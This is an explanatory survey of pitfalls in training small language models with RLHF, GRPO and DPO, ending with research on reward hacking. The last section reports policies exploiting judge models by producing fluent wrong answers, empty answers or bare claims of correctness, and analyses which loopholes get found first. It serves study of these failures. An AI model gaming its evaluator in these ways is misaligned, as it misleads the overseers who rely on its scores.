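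Copying a KL coefficient from another project is risky because, as the previous section showed, its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. GRPO removes that scale by dividing by the standard deviation, and most code applies the KL penalty separately. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) used GRPO with a coefficient of 0.04, which may be a much stronger or weaker constraint than Huang and colleagues' 0.05. Trying values a factor of three apart and comparing the KL that each run reaches is more useful.

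Some projects drop the KL penalty entirely. Liu, Chen and colleagues do so because they check their model's answers with a rule, which remains accurate however far the policy moves. A reward model trained on a labeller's choices may become less accurate as the policy moves, so an RLAIF experiment should normally keep the penalty.

The KL estimate can also reveal a bug. The logged value is an average of log-probability differences, which can be negative for individual responses, but the true KL cannot be negative. If the average stays below zero over many batches, the responses probably don't come from the distribution the training code assumes. A common cause is sampling at a temperature of 0.7 but calculating the log-probabilities at a temperature of 1.

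### Sharpening and lost diversity

Even with a perfect reward, the policy gradient reinforces common correct answers more strongly than equally good rare ones. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer with probability 0.6, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, so the average reward is 0.7 and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.3. The expected gradient on an answer's logit is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the common answer and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for the rare one, so the common answer's logit rises six times as fast.

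Researchers use the term "sharpening" for this concentration on answers the model already favoured. The KL-penalised optimum would keep the two correct answers at their original ratio of six to one. As the common answer gains probability, its penalty grows and eventually slows the sharpening. But with a low β or a short run, the policy may lose most of its diversity before that happens.

Average reward doesn't show the loss, so researchers measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with a version that gives more credit to rarer correct solutions, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each. On competition problems, both versions averaged a little over 8% pass@1. With 256 attempts, ordinary GRPO solved 45.2% and the modified version solved 48.5%, and the modified version did better in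 all three seeds. Ordinary GRPO had evidently lost, or failed to develop, some less common ways of reaching a correct answer.

Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add beyond sharpening the abilities a model already has. Verma devotes a chapter to the claim that it sharpens a model without expanding its abilities. Results from Liu, Chen and colleagues give this claim some support. Reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B at maths until they had pretrained it on more mathematical text. They also found that training on simple school problems nearly doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on harder ones with the model's usual template. The simple problems could hardly have taught it harder mathematics, so the training probably made it more reliable at using methods it already knew.

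The main warning sign is a rapid fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. Some decline is normal, because the policy is supposed to develop preferences. The decline becomes a problem when the eight responses in each group are nearly identical, because GRPO learns by comparing them. In one of Verma's projects, which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, entropy collapsed at step 30.

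Raising β, sampling at a higher temperature or stopping earlier can help limit diversity loss. Another remedy is to raise only the upper clipping limit, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012 before clipping applies, while a token at 0.60 can reach 0.72. Verma found that raising the upper limit alone didn't stabilise his search model. Diversity doesn't always fall much. In Haque and colleagues' 250-step runs, the proportion of distinct words changed by no more than 0.04 in 14 of the 15 models.

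### Length drift

Responses often become longer or shorter during training for reasons unrelated to quality. Standard GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. For an advantage of 1, each token has a weight of 0.1 in a 10-token response and 0.01 in a 100-token response. Training therefore reinforces each token of a correct response more strongly when the response is short, and penalises each token of an incorrect response less when the response is long. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that this makes correct answers shorter and incorrect ones longer.

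Dr. GRPO fixes this by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum response length. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both versions. Under standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers substantially shorter. Switching to PPO doesn't necessarily help. Its published formula doesn't divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations that Liu, Chen and colleagues checked did.

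The labeller's preference for length can have a similar effect, and the logs can help distinguish the two causes. If mainly the low-scoring responses get longer, the loss is a likely cause. If longer responses consistently score higher within the same group, the labeller or reward model is more likely responsible. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) checked for the loss's length bias by repeating its main comparison with the unbiased loss. The pattern was the same, so the length bias couldn't explain the result.

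Adding a length penalty can make the problem worse. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), every configuration with a positive value of one length-penalty coefficient eventually collapsed into very short reasoning and lower accuracy. Setting the coefficient to zero was safer, but one such run, started from a different initialisation, still collapsed. Giving every response the same number of tokens, the earlier remedy for length bias in the labels, also prevents length drift, because dividing by length then affects every response equally.

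### Variation between seeds

The two failed 1-billion-parameter runs in Huang and colleagues' study differed from the two that didn't over-optimise only in their random seed. The seed can affect several stages of training, including SFT, the reward model, the order of the prompts and the responses the policy samples. Early samples matter most because they change the policy that generates all the later ones.

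Larger models seem to vary less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code, using three seeds per setting, and found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and 0.5 or less at 32 billion. In *QLPO* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B had an average accuracy of 43.0% over three GRPO runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Its response length varied much more, averaging 2,095 tokens with a standard deviation of 245. So a property that isn't directly rewarded can vary far more than the score, and interpretability researchers often want to study such properties.

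There is little evidence on models below 2 billion parameters. Haque and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from 200 prompts for each trained model, without repeating the training. Those intervals show whether a particular policy improved, but not whether a policy from another training run would.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d, an experimenter needs about 16 · (s/d)² runs per condition, where s is the standard deviation across runs. Detecting a one-point difference takes about eight runs per condition if s is 0.7 points, and detecting a three-point difference takes about 44 if s is 5 points. The formula assumes that results cluster around an average, which isn't true when some runs collapse. If one run in five collapses, an experimenter who trains three has about an even chance of seeing no collapses.

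A small test set adds another source of error. Verma mentions that the ranking in one evaluation changed when he expanded it from 36 examples to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and 2 with 500.

### When sampling and training disagree

Many projects generate responses with a fast inference program and calculate gradients with separate training code. Both load the same weights, but they round differently and do calculations in a different order, so their token probabilities differ slightly. The responses therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

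The average difference is small, but a few tokens can be far off. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports cases where the two programs' probabilities for the same token differed by as much as 1.0, the largest difference possible. According to *LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a multimodal model, a single token with a large mismatch can often trigger a collapse. For example, a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the inference program but 0.01 in the training code, so an ordinary choice looks extremely unlikely during training. The signs are sudden increases in entropy and gradient size, which the team prevented by filtering out the affected data.

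*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several other remedies. One is to multiply each token's update by the ratio of its training probability to its sampling probability, with an upper limit on the ratio. Another is to pass the sampled token IDs straight to the trainer, because converting them to text and back can change them. For example, a policy might generate "cheerful" as "cheer" and "ful", but the tokeniser might then encode the word as a single token.

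A toy experiment can avoid most of this by sampling with the same code it uses for training. That would be too slow for a large model, but a two-layer policy generates text quickly. The experimenter should still recalculate the log-probabilities of one batch before any update and check that every ratio is very close to 1.

### Details that can ruin a run

Low numerical precision can cause large errors even when one program does everything. Many training programs store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant digits. It rounds a log-probability near −5 to the nearest 0.03, and a response's total log-probability near −100 to the nearest 0.5. PPO computes probability ratios by subtracting two such numbers and taking the exponential, which magnifies the error. Haque and colleagues report ratios above a million in models with fewer than 200 million parameters. They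 switched to 32-bit numbers for PPO, which takes few extra resources at this size.

They also found a bug that prevented training without producing an error. They were using LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. Some versions of the software froze the added matrices as well, so the program sampled responses and calculated losses but never changed the policy. Comparing the weights before and after one update reveals the bug. In a toy model, training all the weights is simpler than using LoRA.

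To keep the remaining runs stable, Haque and colleagues rescaled and clipped extreme rewards, skipped any mini-batch whose average ratio exceeded 5, and restored the previous weights after a numerical error. On a 70-million-parameter model, this was the only one of three setups that trained properly for all 250 steps, but the policy's reward still fell slightly, by 0.08. These safeguards can keep a run going, but they can't make up for a poor reward or a starting model that doesn't write fluently.

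Programmers often use the end-of-text token, which marks where a response stops, as padding to make all the sequences in a batch equally long. Training code ignores padding, so the model never learns to produce the token and keeps generating text until it reaches the length limit. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token.

Their reward model also gives a meaningful score only at the end-of-text token, because they trained it on complete responses. They gave any response without that token a fixed reward of −1. This discourages unfinished responses only if most finished ones score above −1. In one of their examples, a reward model gave an ordinary SFT summary −3.4. A policy that usually scored that low would get a higher reward by never finishing its responses, so the experimenter should check the distribution of SFT rewards before choosing the penalty.

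Huang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. This keeps the ranking of finished responses the same but changes how a fixed −1 compares with the other scores. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time, so the ratios aren't 1 even before the first update.

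Rescaling rewards within each batch is optional and can affect the output. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it made summaries shorter and lowered GPT-3.5's preference for them. Policies trained with and without rescaling performed similarly when their summaries were the same length, so rescaling seems to have mainly changed length.

### What DPO avoids

Because DPO doesn't sample during training, it avoids several of the failures above, including uniform groups, mismatched sampling code and incorrect rewards for unfinished responses. It also trains faster and has fewer settings to tune. Numerical precision, dropout and the end-of-text token can still cause problems, because DPO also compares log-probabilities.

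As the previous section explained, DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and it cannot correct what the policy starts to write outside the dataset. Huang and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries generally fell during training. DPO's implicit reward also predicted human choices on held-out pairs less accurately than an ordinary reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds.

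The reward model may have an easier task than DPO because it can change its score through a single output layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to express the same preference. This difference matters when using DPO's implicit reward to work out what a policy has learned.

On a simple enough task, the choice of algorithm may barely affect the results. *RLHF for Very Small LLMs*, an online project report, compares PPO, DPO and a related method, KTO, on GPT-2 small. The methods produced results of similar quality when the model had to extract a family tree from a written description. The team wrote its own trainers because the existing training library was slow and leaked memory.

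Running DPO first is a sensible way to debug a small project. If DPO moves the policy in the intended direction, the labels and the SFT model are probably usable, and if PPO or GRPO later fails, the experimenter can look for the cause in the reward model, the sampling or the settings. If DPO has no effect, a more complicated algorithm is unlikely to help until the experimenter has checked the data.

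## How small the trained model can be

Preference training mostly makes some of the responses a model already writes more likely. A model is therefore large enough if its responses to the same prompt vary in the quality the experimenter wants to train for, and if the labeller can detect the difference.

### Testing a policy before training it

The formula for the optimal policy makes the test more precise. Let λ stand for 1/β, so that a higher λ means a weaker KL penalty. For one prompt, Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(λ·r(y)) over all responses. Differentiating log Z with respect to λ gives the optimal policy's expected reward, and differentiating again gives the variance of its rewards:

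dE[r] / dλ = Var(r).

Weakening the penalty therefore raises the expected reward at a rate equal to the variance. If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the variance is zero and no value of β will raise the expected reward.

Suppose the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Raising the average reward by g requires a KL divergence of g² / (2s²). For a gain of 1, that is 0.5 if s is 1, but 12.5 if s is 0.2. A policy whose responses are all similar therefore has to move much further from the reference model for the same gain, into text where the reward model is less reliable. A small model may also be unable to write responses good enough to reach the target.

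An experimenter can check this in an afternoon by sampling eight responses to each of 100 prompts and keeping the one the labeller ranks highest for each. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of eight is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. A person then compares each top-ranked response with a random one of the other seven, without knowing which is which. If the person prefers the labeller's choice only about half the time, either the responses differ too little or the labeller can't distinguish them, and reinforcement learning will probably fail too.

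A smaller model can even be better at producing responses to label. Kundu and colleagues trained three reward models on pairs of responses generated by models with 6.4, 22 and 175 billion parameters, using the same labeller each time. The reward model trained on the smallest model's responses did best, possibly because those responses were more varied.

### One and two layers

A one-layer policy should probably write a single word. For example, it could complete "Tom lost his ball. He felt", and the labeller could prefer the feeling that fits. One layer can compute this with a skip-trigram, in which an attention head links "felt" to "lost" and makes "sad" more probable. The policy passes the test if, before reinforcement learning, it sometimes writes "happy" and sometimes "sad" after this prompt.

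One-word responses also remove most of the difficulties in the previous section. If the experimenter restricts the policy to 500 likely words, the labeller can score every possible response to a prompt. The experimenter can then calculate the exact policy gradient, the optimal policy and Z by adding up 500 terms. However, a one-word task can't reveal planning over several tokens, which was one of the things Nanda hoped to find.

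A two-layer policy can also copy from the prompt using induction heads. A suitable preference would be for continuations that keep calling a child by the name given in the first sentence. A few lines of code could also check whether the name stays the same, which would make the labeller's mistakes easy to find.

Writing whole stories is harder. *TinyStories* (2023) introduced a dataset of simple children's stories and used it to train models with roughly 1 to 35 million parameters, each in at most 30 hours on one GPU. GPT-4 graded the models' writing out of 10.

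| Vector length | Layers | Grammar | Consistency | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 4.33 | 2.41 | 3.40 |
| 64 | 4 | 5.31 | 3.77 | 3.71 |
| 64 | 12 | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.39 |
| 128 | 2 | 6.43 | 4.75 | 4.89 |
| 128 | 4 | 6.91 | 6.60 | 5.53 |
| 128 | 12 | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.58 |

The two-layer model with vectors of length 128 did at least as well as the 12-layer model with vectors of length 64. An experimenter who wants few layers should therefore try a wider model before a deeper one. Depth still matters for consistency. At the larger width, going from two to four layers raised consistency by 1.85 points but grammar by only 0.48.

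A two-layer model of this kind writes readable sentences that often don't fit together. Training it to prefer cheerful words could work, but labels for which of two stories has the better plot would probably be mostly noise. With four or more layers, "prefer the story with the happier ending" becomes a reasonable task.

### GPT-2 small

The evidence is mixed for models with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. *BabyStories* (2023) pretrained two sizes of GPT-2 on the same 100 million words, then used RLHF to try to improve their storytelling. The 774-million-parameter model improved noticeably, but RLHF had little or a negative effect on the 125-million-parameter model.

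The *TinyStories* models are even smaller and write coherent stories, so size alone can't explain the failure. A model trained only on simple children's stories can write them well with far fewer parameters than one trained on many kinds of text.

Haque and colleagues had more success with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on the same children's stories. The average reward rose from −4.28 to −2.92. In one example, the SFT model got stuck in a loop about a boy who said he couldn't do the laundry, while the PPO policy had him run to the machine and wash the clothes. The policy wrote both loops and sensible continuations, and the reward model could score the sensible ones higher because it had learned to penalise damaged text.

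*Once Upon a Time* (2025) applied AI feedback to a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. After pretraining on 900 million words, the student model wrote stories, a fixed teacher model scored them, and PPO used the scores as rewards. The researchers note that the student first had to produce something like a story for the scores to be of much use.

Sentiment is an easier target at this size. *Is PPO Hackable* and its companion article, *Are PPOed Models Hackable*, describe a GPT-2 model that researchers fine-tuned on film reviews and then trained with PPO to write positive ones. Film reviews include both praise and complaints, so the model's samples already varied in sentiment before PPO.

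Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, had less success with music. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, he describes collecting about 7,400 ratings of tunes in a text notation between November 2019 and January 2020. The tuned model won 93 of 210 blind comparisons with the untuned one, or 44% with a standard error of about 3.4 points, which shows no sign of improvement.

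Branwen suspected he had too few ratings, since an earlier OpenAI project had needed up to 60,000 for some tasks. A language model labeller could supply that many cheaply. But more labels might not have fixed everything, because his small reward model failed to detect even obvious repetition.

One of his bugs also left the policy with nothing to learn from, because every sample got the same reward. OpenAI's code gave a fixed reward of −1 to any sample without a full stop near the start. The music notation rarely uses full stops, so every tune scored −1.

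### Constitutional AI on smaller models

Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters can summarise posts, answer questions and refuse requests, so an experimenter can use preferences about content as well as style. On Reddit summaries, Huang and colleagues found that the gains from RLHF grew with model size from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Their 2.8-billion-parameter policy outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter policy.

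Several researchers have tried Constitutional AI at this scale, far below the 52 billion parameters of Anthropic's original model. The full method has a supervised stage before the AI labelling, in which a model answers a harmful question, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. SFT on the rewritten answers produces the starting policy for preference training.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse*, repeated both stages with Llama 3-8B. The model first learned from a public dataset to follow instructions, then wrote and revised answers to harmful questions. Zhang used 10,000 of these conversations for SFT. The resulting model answered each question twice, GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer, and Zhang used about 5,000 of these pairs for DPO.

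On a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that got a harmful answer) fell from 71% to 42%, a relative reduction of 40.8%. Helpfulness on MT-Bench fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. The baseline was the instruction-tuned model before SFT or DPO, so the results don't show how much each stage contributed to these changes.

The final model also showed signs of collapse, ending some answers with repeated polite closing lines and smiley faces. Zhang traced this to the SFT data, because many of the model's own revisions contained repeated emojis. DPO on GPT-4o's labels came later but could have made the repetition worse if GPT-4o tended to choose answers with friendly endings.

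Sampling from the SFT model would show whether the repetition began before DPO. Counting the closing lines in preferred and rejected answers would show whether the labels favoured them. Zhang reports neither check, nor a second run on cleaned data, so the SFT explanation is plausible but untested.

The repetition may also explain some of the lost helpfulness. Zhang attributes the loss to refusals, but most MT-Bench questions are ordinary ones. The score for the first question in each conversation fell only from 6.84 to 6.63, while the score for the follow-up fell from 5.28 to 4.28. Repeated farewells in the first answer could make the second answer worse.

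Zhang concludes that only larger models can improve through self-critique. Results from one model size can't establish that, especially when a simple filter could remove the suspected cause from the training data.

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs*, tested only the self-critique step. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised their answers and rewrote them. The study did not train the models or use a preference labeller, so it provides no evidence on whether labels, SFT or DPO cause collapse.

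The results depended on the model family. Llama 3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama reduced harm the most. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify harmful answers, and some critiques suggested ways to improve those answers.

The comparison between model families isn't entirely fair. The researchers first removed the models' tendency to refuse by deleting one direction from their activations, which damaged some models more than others. Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, while Llama's fell by less than one percentage point. Gemma's fell by only two points, so damage to moral judgement may not explain its poor results.

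After the change, Qwen nearly always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, but it could still identify harm in multiple-choice questions. A small model that writes poor critiques might therefore be a usable labeller if it only has to choose between two answers.

### Do general principles need a large model?

Kundu and colleagues found that labels from their general instruction seemed effective only for reward models with 175 billion parameters. They varied only the size of the reward model, from 6.4 to 175 billion parameters, and always used a 175-billion-parameter labeller. They did not test small policies, so this result does not establish a minimum size for policies.

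The threshold also applied only to traits such as a stated desire for power, which the team tested with nine sets of questions. On ordinary harmful content, even the smaller models trained on the general principle did fairly well. Reward models trained on specific principles also improved sharply between 52 and 175 billion parameters, so the difficulty wasn't unique to the general instruction.

Later work suggests that much smaller models can benefit from general principles. In *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (2025), Lyu, Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to answer mental-health questions. The model revised its own answers and then labelled its own response pairs. Trained evaluators scored the results out of 50:

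| Model | Principles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None, no further training | 13.74 |
| 1 billion parameters | General | 18.29 |
| 1 billion parameters | Specific | 24.08 |
| 3 billion parameters | None, no further training | 19.92 |

The gain from general principles could partly come from training on mental-health conversations, which the untrained model never saw. The gap between general and specific principles is more informative because both models trained on the same kind of data. But one specific principle was to include crisis resources, and one of the five scores measured whether the model did so. Lyu and colleagues don't report any collapse, and they don't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the revised answers.

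Small models have therefore probably passed the 2023 threshold, but this is not proven. Reward models with 8 billion parameters now perform well on general benchmarks, but Lyu and colleagues tested a policy on different questions. A direct test would be to train a current 8-billion-parameter reward model on labels from the general instruction and repeat the nine trait tests.

### Has anyone carried out Nanda's experiment?

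Apparently nobody has published a study that trains a one- or two-layer language model on a larger model's preference labels and then reverse engineers it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists this as problem 8.14, and in March 2026 it showed no finished work on the problem and nobody currently working on it. The same tracker's separate page on reinforcement learning, *RL interpretability*, still showed no work on it in May. Two searches of arXiv and two of the wider web in late 2026 also found no such study, though so few searches could easily miss a student project or a paper that uses different terms.

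The closest published papers each cover part of the problem. *Once Upon a Time* uses a small policy and a language model judge, but the policy has GPT-2 small's 12 layers. *Is PPO Hackable* examines GPT-2's weights and activations before and after PPO, but its reward comes from DistilBERT, a small classifier trained to detect positive sentiment. *RLHF for Very Small LLMs* compares training methods on GPT-2 small but doesn't study the model's internals.

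Two interpretability forum posts come closer. *Exploratory Analysis of RLHF Transformers* cites Nanda's list and shows how to break an RLHF model's behaviour into small pieces and find where the network computes each one. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* analyses circuits in a small transformer that imitates agents in a grid world, but the transformer isn't a language model and wasn't trained on preference labels.

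Nanda also proposed using larger policies, from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-J, in *200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*. He expected them to be more painful to train but more interesting to interpret, because they could do more interesting tasks. For a first attempt, a two-layer model trained on simple stories seems better, since it can write text that varies in mood and is small enough to examine one attention head at a time.

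## How the policy exploits its labeller

A policy that learns to exploit its labeller's mistakes can keep scoring higher while its responses get worse. To detect this, an experimenter needs a gold reward, a trusted measure of quality not used in training, such as an answer key or a person's judgement.

### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023; first posted in 2022) measured this problem without paying for human labels. It used one reward model, the gold model, in place of people. The gold model's labels trained a second reward model, the proxy, and the policies trained on the proxy's scores. Because the gold model could score any response, both scores could be tracked throughout training. The gold score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage when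 a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward.

A short formula fits the curve for reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward is

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gain peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when log d = a/b. Between those points d grows by a factor of e, so the KL divergence grows by e², or about 7.4. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.4. The gold reward peaks at a KL of 20, with a gain of 1.8, and by a KL of 148 the policy is no better than before training.

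Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained on the same reward model. The larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was similar. They tested only these two sizes, so this may not hold for a toy policy.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the gold reward and had it compare the policy's responses with the ones in the dataset. The formula above fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length, so toy policies may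 be especially prone to this.

### Mistakes the labeller makes from the start

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model was also the labeller, so every label was correct by definition. The policy could exploit only the difference between those labels and what the reward model had learned from them. Retraining the reward model on new labels, the remedy given earlier for staleness, should reduce that difference. But a language model labeller makes mistakes, and its new labels will repeat them. If the labeller scores responses directly, without a reward model, the policy can exploit those mistakes from the first training step, and the gold reward may never rise.

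Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, demonstrated this exploitation with Qwen3 models and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each model answered the questions, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou made the models answer without written reasoning to keep their accuracy low. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward, with the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. The judge's mistakes, rather than DPO alone, therefore caused the inflated scores.

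A judge's acceptance rate is

accuracy × t + (1 − accuracy) × f,

where t is the share of correct answers it accepts and f is the share of wrong ones, its false-positive rate. Zhou's judge started with t at 0.96 and f at 0.65, so with an accuracy of 0.21 it accepted 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65, or 72% of answers. In one full run, training raised f to 0.91 and left t almost unchanged.

Since f can't exceed 1, the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. The gap can reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 16 for one that is right 84% of the time. When Zhou let the same model reason in writing, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap reached 9 points. The gap can therefore be largest for a small policy on a task it usually fails.

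### Small policies against frozen judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which most academic groups could afford to train. Wang first fine-tuned them on 2,000 GSM8K solutions. During reinforcement learning, Wang gave a frozen judge model each problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and asked it whether the final answer was right. The reward came from the difference between the judge's logits for "Yes" and "No". Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty, and measured accuracy on 200 held-out problems using each policy's most likely answers.

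| Judge | Policy | Accuracy, step 0 to 150 | Acceptance, step 0 to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.33 to 0.09 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.61 to 0.43 | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.33 to 0.25 | 0.57 to 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.61 to 0.59 | 0.69 to 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.33 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.61 to 0.61 | 0.66 to 0.78 |

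In the first row, the judge ended up accepting nearly every answer, although 91% of them were wrong. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy stayed flat and acceptance rose only moderately.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake. In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution. Someone skimming the training samples could easily miss such a mistake.

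The policies might not have improved under any reward, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judge's rewards probably did prevent it from improving. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059), which is not a detectable improvement, so its lack of improvement under the judges can't be attributed to them. Its collapse to 0.09 can still be attributed to the judges, because its accuracy under the answer key was 0.32 at step 150. This control used only two seeds for each policy.

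Accuracy on the training samples would have been misleading. Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 points for the larger one in the first 50 steps. The accuracy of the policies' most likely answers barely changed, so the gain came mostly from the sharpening described earlier.

Wang compared judges by how much each one's false-positive rate rose, as a fraction of the largest rise possible. The 7-billion-parameter judge at first accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, so its rate could rise by at most 84 percentage points. The rate later settled at around 47%, a rise of 31 points, or about 0.37 of the maximum. For the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the fraction was 0.98.

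Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, this plateau tended to be lower for better judges. Wang measured a judge's quality before training by how often it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The rank correlation between this measure and the plateau was −0.69. Within each model family, the larger judge was also harder to fool. But size was a poor guide across families. With the smaller policy, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for OLMo-2-7B.

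Twelve combinations, each with only two to four seeds, are too few to establish a general rule. The confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and it is too narrow because the combinations share judges and policies. Wang also tested whether the judge's own quality matters more than its advantage over the policy. One comparison suggested that it does. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy fooled a judge six times its size, and did so 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy fooled a judge five times its size. The full data couldn't settle which matters more. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

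### Which mistake the policy finds first

A labeller can have many weaknesses, and the policy may never find most of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which weakness a policy would exploit first. Their judges saw the correct answer and only had to compare it with the policy's. Some judges still accepted answers without content, or bare claims that the answer was correct.

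Their prediction uses a quantity they call exposure, which is how often the policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Both factors matter because training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge rewards it.

For an invented example, take three patterns and a run that samples 256 responses per step.

| Pattern | Share of responses | Wrongly accepted | Rewarded responses per step |
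|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without content | 2% | 30% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 1.5 |
| Bare claim to be correct | 0.5% | 90% | 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2 |
| Question copied out again | 4% | 5% | 256 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.5 |

The answer without content has the highest exposure, although the bare claim fools the judge most often and the copied question appears most often in the policy's samples. If a policy needs about 400 rewarded examples to take up a pattern, it would reach that number in about 260 steps for the answer without content and 350 for the bare claim. The real process is faster, because each reward makes the pattern more common.

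Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO in 36 main runs, using seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. Exposure, which combines the judge's error rate on a pattern with how often the policy produces it, correctly identified the first exploited pattern in all 12. The error rate alone identified it in 6, and the frequency alone in 2. As exposure rose, the number of steps before exploitation fell roughly in proportion.

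Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model fitted any of the 14 types of pattern the team studied, so the team added the patterns to the SFT data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in most runs. In six further runs, two patterns together made up only 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure correctly predicted the exploited pattern in all six. The runs without added patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The study is therefore good evidence about which of the available patterns a policy will exploit, but it doesn't show that an ordinary small policy would soon discover one on its own. Wang's policies didn't need added patterns, because ordinary wrong solutions are common from the start.

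Exploitation also occurred only on hard prompts, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard prompts, so each accepted response had an advantage of about 1.9. On easy prompts they accepted about 64%, and the advantage was about 0.7. The same empty answer was therefore reinforced more than twice as strongly on hard prompts, where few genuine attempts succeeded. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would still leave advantages of 0.8 and 0.36, so that change alone wouldn't remove the effect. The hard and easy prompts also came from different mixtures of datasets, which could account for some of the difference.

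Exposure predicts only the first exploited pattern. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. Once most responses in a group use the first pattern, it earns little more than the group's average reward, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still gain an advantage.

### Preferences without a right answer

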